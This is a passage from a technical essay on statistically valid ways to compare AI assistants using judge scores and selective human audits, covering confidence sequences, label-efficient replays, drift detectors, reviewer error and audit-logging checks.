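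Ao and colleagues write that the gap of 0.17 let the intervals separate within 200 evaluations, but they give no stopping times. Each run made about 600 API calls, close to the 590 of the MT-Bench runs, which all reached the same limit. The March formula also gives a half-width of 0.21 for the cheap score alone after 100 evaluations of each leader. The two half-widths add up to 0.42, far more than the gap, even before adding the much wider residual term. So although the highest estimate was right 40 times, the printed intervals almost certainly did not certify it.

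The task also needed little human review. All three configurations had an accuracy of about 0.85, so they differed mainly in output length, which a computer can count. The judge's prompt included the true priority, which a company would learn only from an audit. And the scores don't fit the stated formula. The configuration that scored 0.284 could write at most 200 tokens, so its penalty was at most 0.33. With an accuracy of 0.85, it should have scored at least 0.52.

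In the service-design study, each candidate combined a routing rule, a prompt and a model, and response times were simulated. Two candidates tied for best at 0.890, and the next scored 0.876. A stopping rule without a tolerance can't resolve a tie and, as expected, every run reached 500 evaluations. The share of runs that chose either of the tied candidates rose from 75% at a 6% audit rate to 85% at a 50% rate, compared with 33% for random choice.

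But the runs did not split evenly between the two tied configurations. At the 50% audit rate, they chose the designated best one 2% of the time and the other 83% of the time. Something other than the outcome must have favoured one of them, perhaps the judge or a tie-breaking rule. This judge's input also included the correct priority. The November version keeps the study only as an example of how to construct an outcome.

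MT-Bench is a public set of multi-turn questions with human preferences between pairs of answers. The March study compared six older models, from gpt-4 down to llama-13b. It picked gpt-4, the best by human preference, in 20% of runs at a 5% audit rate and 45% at a 50% rate. A random guess would succeed 17% of the time. (The paper reports ten runs per audit rate, which can't produce a figure of 45%.)

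Ao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to judge bias and close competition. But the corrected score removes judge bias on average, so noise seems the better explanation. At a 10% audit rate, 200 evaluations yield about 20 human labels, or three or four per model.

### One label for four classifiers

The November version replaces these studies with replays. The BANKING77 replay compares two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, each with a direct prompt and a prompt that asks it to resolve ambiguity. All four configurations classified the 385 banking queries before any label was revealed. Accuracy was 86.0% and 86.8% for Fable and 94.8% and 91.4% for Astra.

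One label for a query's true intent is enough to score all four answers. The next table shows the average over 400 random orders in which labels are bought, with a stopping tolerance of 0.01. A label costs 1 unit, and generating the 1,540 answers costs 15.4 units.

| Which query to label next | Labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any query at random | 222.1 | 237.5 |
| A random query on which the answers differ | 27.7 | 43.1 |
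| The group expected to narrow an unresolved comparison most | 24.0 | 39.4 |

Every run stopped with an acceptable choice. Nearly all of the saving came from skipping the 338 queries on which all four configurations agreed. This step only requires comparing the answers, without a judge or a statistical model. The more elaborate rule cut the remaining cost by 8.6%.

In a separate set of 77 queries with a tolerance of 0.05, the procedure stopped without requesting any labels. This can happen when the chosen candidate differs from each rival on at most three queries, because whatever the labels are, no rival can then be ahead by more than $3/77$, or 3.9 percentage points, which is within the tolerance.

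### Why a fixed pool needs fewer labels

In a replay, the queries and their labels are fixed, and only the choice of which label to reveal next is random. The procedure never reveals the same label twice, so each revealed label narrows down what the remaining ones can be, whereas with fresh draws each new case is as uncertain as the last.

The replays use a confidence sequence for such pools. Suppose a group contains $M$ queries and a candidate is right on an unknown number $m$ of them. After $n$ random labels, $s$ of which show a correct answer, the chance of that count is

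$$H_m(s,n) = \frac{\binom{m}{s}\binom{M-m}{n-s}}{\binom{M}{n}}.$$

A gambler betting against $m$ spreads the stake evenly over all possible totals from 0 to $M$. Under this mixture, every count from 0 to $n$ has probability $1/(n+1)$, so the gambler's wealth is $1/((n+1)H_m)$. By Ville's inequality, the procedure may discard every $m$ for which this wealth exceeds $1/\alpha$, that is, when $H_m(s,n) < \alpha/(n+1)$.

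For example, suppose the first five labels from a pool of ten queries all show correct answers. If the candidate were right on exactly five of the ten, the chance of seeing those five first would be $1/252 = 0.004$, which is below $0.05/6 = 0.008$. The total must therefore be at least six. With fresh draws, the same bet after five successes would rule out only success rates below 0.38.

The resulting claim is narrower because it covers only the queries in the pool. On those 385 queries, one Astra prompt gets 13 more correct answers than the other, a lead of 3.4 points that full labelling establishes without sampling error. For future queries, an ordinary 95% interval around the lead would have a half-width between 1.8 and 3.5 points, depending on how many queries only one prompt gets right, so it might include zero. The pool also has five queries for each of 77 intents, whereas real customers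 ask about some intents much more often than others.

### Cheap scores and human preferences

The replay with human preferences described earlier used the same pool method on MT-Bench data. Ao and colleagues chose the labelling rule on a separate set of 1,316 human judgments before testing it on the 2,039. A human judgment cost 1 unit, and a judge score cost 0.01.

Auditing that targeted unresolved comparisons and used judge scores required 1,098 units, 3.06% fewer than the same rule without the scores (97.5% interval for the reduction, 1.04% to 5.00%). Variance-based auditing with the same scores required 1,539 units, 40% more than the targeted rule with scores.

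Even the small saving depends on the price of judge calls. Using judge scores for about 1,118 comparisons avoided about 46 human judgments. At the prices quoted earlier, one cent for a judge call and twenty cents for a human judgment, those scores would cost as much as 56 human judgments, which is more than they saved. The best rule also used more than half of the pool's human judgments, which helps explain why the March runs, with 10 to 100 labels each, so often chose the wrong model.

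### What independent studies found

The other studies measure different things, and none tests selective, delayed audits of several candidates.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who look for weaknesses by choosing each test case in response to earlier results. These auditors often use only 10 to 50 cases in total and record no selection probabilities. Their results can be used to test the hypothesis that the system scores at least $q$ in every group of cases above a minimum size, but not to estimate average performance.

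In the simplest version, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $(q-\delta)/q$ after a success and by $(1-q+\delta)/(1-q)$ after a failure. With $q = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.4$, a success halves the wealth and a failure triples it. Ten failures in 20 cases turn one dollar into $3^{10}/2^{10} \approx 58$ dollars, enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations in their experiments.

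A second test, for the opposite outcome, starts from the hypothesis that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within a set budget. Rejecting that hypothesis means the system passed this audit. A pass shows general robustness only if the search would eventually find any failing group that exists. The method could expose a serious weakness in the leading assistant, but it can't determine which assistant has the higher audited mean.

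Using a confidence sequence, Lin and colleagues' audit of Kenyan species labels needed a median of 603 reviews to reach two-point precision. For the same precision, fixed-sample methods needed 4,154 reviews with an exact bound by Serfling and 1,481 with a normal interval that used the true variance. The confidence sequence needed fewer because it used predictions and sent reviewers to the uncertain groups, while the fixed-sample methods drew labels at random. On a text-labelling dataset, an older method for financial audits needed a lower median number of reviews, but it reached the target within the budget in only three quarters of runs, while Lin and colleagues' method did so in every run.

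Their data also show that an error rate may not reflect how much the errors change a result. The submitted labels implied a biodiversity score of 8.16, but the experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94. Mistaking cattle for lions affects the score more than confusing two common, related species, because it adds a rare species to the record.

Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* (2026) compares ways of running a model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers first. An answer earns credit only if it is correct and arrives before the deadline. Gao replayed stored outputs of Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks. The apparent leader changed with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the wealth of 20 needed at the 5% level, and the highest wealth was 3.675.

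That highest value came from 120 prompts, of which only three separated the two policies. Only those three provide evidence, and each can at most double the gambler's wealth, so it cannot exceed 8. Reaching 20 requires at least five such prompts, all favouring the same policy. Correcting for all comparisons in the study raises the threshold to 1,440, which requires at least 11. The failure to certify a winner therefore reflects the small number of informative prompts more than the policies themselves.

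### When users or models change

The proofs assume that each assistant has one audited mean throughout the run. If a vendor updates a model or the mix of customers changes, there is a different mean $\theta_i$ at each evaluation. The differences $H_i - \theta_i$ still average zero given the record, so with equal weights the confidence sequence covers the running average

$$\bar\theta_N = \frac1N\sum_{i \le N}\theta_i.$$

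Choe and Ramdas use the same kind of target, the average difference in skill so far, to compare forecasters whose relative skill can vary from day to day.

The running average can lead to the wrong decision when a system changes. Suppose Assistant 1 has a mean of 0.70 for 8,000 evaluations, and an update then lowers it to 0.50 for the next 2,000. Its running average is now 0.66, while Assistant 2 has stayed at 0.65. A narrow enough interval would correctly show Assistant 1 ahead on average, although it is now 15 points worse.

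Choosing adaptively which assistant to evaluate can also bias the comparison when case difficulty changes over time. Suppose two equally good assistants both have a mean score of 0.75 in an easy first week and 0.60 in a hard second week. If Assistant 1 gets 80% of its evaluations in the first week and Assistant 2 gets 20%, their averages are 0.72 and 0.63. The intervals may separate, making Assistant 1 wrongly appear better. Running both assistants on the same cases avoids this because the mean difference between their scores is then zero in both weeks.

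A change in the judge does less harm. If an update raises the judge's mean score, the mean residual falls by the same amount, so the audited mean stays the same. The interval may widen, since the residuals may grow, but it doesn't shift towards the judge's new scores.

### Monitors that keep raising alarms

A company could watch for changes and start a new comparison when it finds one, but testing for change after every observation brings back the problem of repeated looks. *Who Drifted* (2026), which separates changes in the evaluated system from changes in its judge, tried an ordinary 5% test on a moving window of recent scores. On two datasets of human-rated text, the test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A calibrated classical detector avoided most false alarms but caught a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of cases. An anytime-valid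 test controlled false alarms without calibration data and needed 120 observations to detect a synthetic shift, compared with 295 for the classical detector.

Restarting an anytime-valid test weakens its guarantee. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) notes that Ville's limit for a single betting game does not carry over to the maximum or sum of many games started at different times, unless the games split the permitted error among them. Detectors that restart, called e-detectors, instead guarantee a minimum average time to the first false alarm. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 observations, so a company that wants at least 10,000 needs a threshold of 10,000.

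Real data can also violate a monitor's assumptions from the outset. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed e-detectors on real forecast streams, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, so replacing one detector with another did not solve the problem. The automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. The measured benefit came from a separate update method that lacked the detectors' statistical guarantee.

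The paper recommends counting alarms on clean data, testing the deployed software where nothing has changed, and checking for dependence. The company could sensibly respond to an alarm with extra audits of recent answers. Switching assistants automatically could do more harm than the change itself.

### Reviewers who err or disagree

A confidence sequence treats the reviewer's verdict as the truth. The March version leaves noisy and inconsistent reviewers to future work, but a short calculation shows when they matter. Suppose an assistant really solves a fraction $t$ of problems. Reviewers reject a good answer with probability $a$ and accept a bad one with probability $b$. The audited mean is then

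$$\theta = (1-a)t + b(1-t) = b + (1-a-b)\,t.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every assistant and add up to less than 1, the ranking stays the same but the gaps shrink. With $a = b = 0.1$, a gap of 0.05 becomes 0.04, and the comparison requires roughly 1.6 times as many evaluations.

The ranking can change if reviewers' error rates differ between assistants. Suppose Assistants 1 and 2 have true success rates of 70% and 65%, and reviewers judge Assistant 1 perfectly but accept 20% of Assistant 2's failures because they sound convincing. Assistant 2's audited mean becomes $0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.72$, which is higher than Assistant 1's 0.70, and more audits would make the company more confident in choosing the worse assistant.

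Hiding the assistant's identity and assigning reviewers at random remove some of these differences, but not a shared bias toward fluent answers. When reviewers have different standards, random assignment makes the audited mean an average over reviewers, which may be enough for the company. The MT-Bench replay similarly keeps each human judgment as a separate record, even when several concern the same pair of answers.

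To correct reviewers' errors, the company can send a random share $\rho$ of audited answers to an expert. The following extension of the corrected score is our own. Let $Y_1$ be the reviewer's verdict, $Y_2$ the expert's, and $B$ equal to 1 if the expert checks the answer:

$$H = F + \frac{A}{\pi}(Y_1 - F) + \frac{AB}{\pi\rho}(Y_2 - Y_1).$$

Both $A/\pi$ and $AB/(\pi\rho)$ have mean 1, so $H$ averages to the expert's verdict. The second correction adds $\frac1\pi\left(\frac1\rho - 1\right)\mathbb{E}[(Y_2-Y_1)^2]$ to the variance. Suppose the expert overrules 5% of verdicts in the earlier example with an average square of 0.70. Rechecking half of the audits makes the leading term of the half-width about 30% larger, and rechecking a tenth makes it about 2.7 times as large. The lower floor, $p\rho$, also increases the correction for rare large errors. Reweighting does not help if experts err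 in the same direction as reviewers.

### Audit probabilities recorded wrongly

If the real probability of an audit is $r\pi$ but the logged probability is $\pi$, the corrected score has a bias of $\mathbb{E}[(r-1)(Y-F)]$. When $r$ is always between 0.9 and 1.1, the bias is at most a tenth of the mean absolute residual, $\mathbb{E}|Y-F|$. For Assistant 2, whose judge scores are 0.7 or 0.9, the mean absolute residual is $0.65 \times 0.2 + 0.35 \times 0.8 = 0.41$. A 10% error in the probabilities could therefore shift its estimate by up to 0.041, which is most of the five-point gap to Assistant 1.

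The company can check the logged audit probabilities with a confidence sequence. If they are right, the running sum of $A_i - \pi_i$ is a martingale whose increments each lie in an interval of length 1, so the doubling-block boundary for a single stream applies. If the logged probability is 10% but staff silently drop half of the requested audits, there will be about 500 fewer audits than expected after 10,000 evaluations, well beyond the boundary of about 280. After 1,000 evaluations, the shortfall of 50 would still be inside the boundary of 66.

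This check can't detect a biased choice of audits when the total is right, as in the earlier example of reviewers who pull complaint cases. To prevent this bias, the company can have software draw and store the random numbers before anyone sees an answer. An independent person can later recompute which answers should have gone to review. If the log gives only a range for the true probabilities, the company can add the largest bias that range allows to the half-width.

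### Cases that depend on one another

Questions that come in groups make an interval too narrow, as with the reading passages in DROP. If outcomes within groups of size $m$ have correlation $c$, the variance of the average is $1 + (m-1)c$ times its value for independent cases. With ten questions per customer and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as usual. The remedy, as with DROP, is to count each customer as one case.

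Random selection from a fixed pool offers another solution. The guarantee by Lin and colleagues holds for every possible set of true labels, however strongly errors cluster, because its randomness comes only from the choice of records. Errors in their species data cluster by camera station, and the method uses this by treating stations as separate groups. A company that draws cases at random from last month's log gets a valid interval for that log, even if an outage caused a hundred related failures on one day. The interval does not estimate how often such outages will happen next month.
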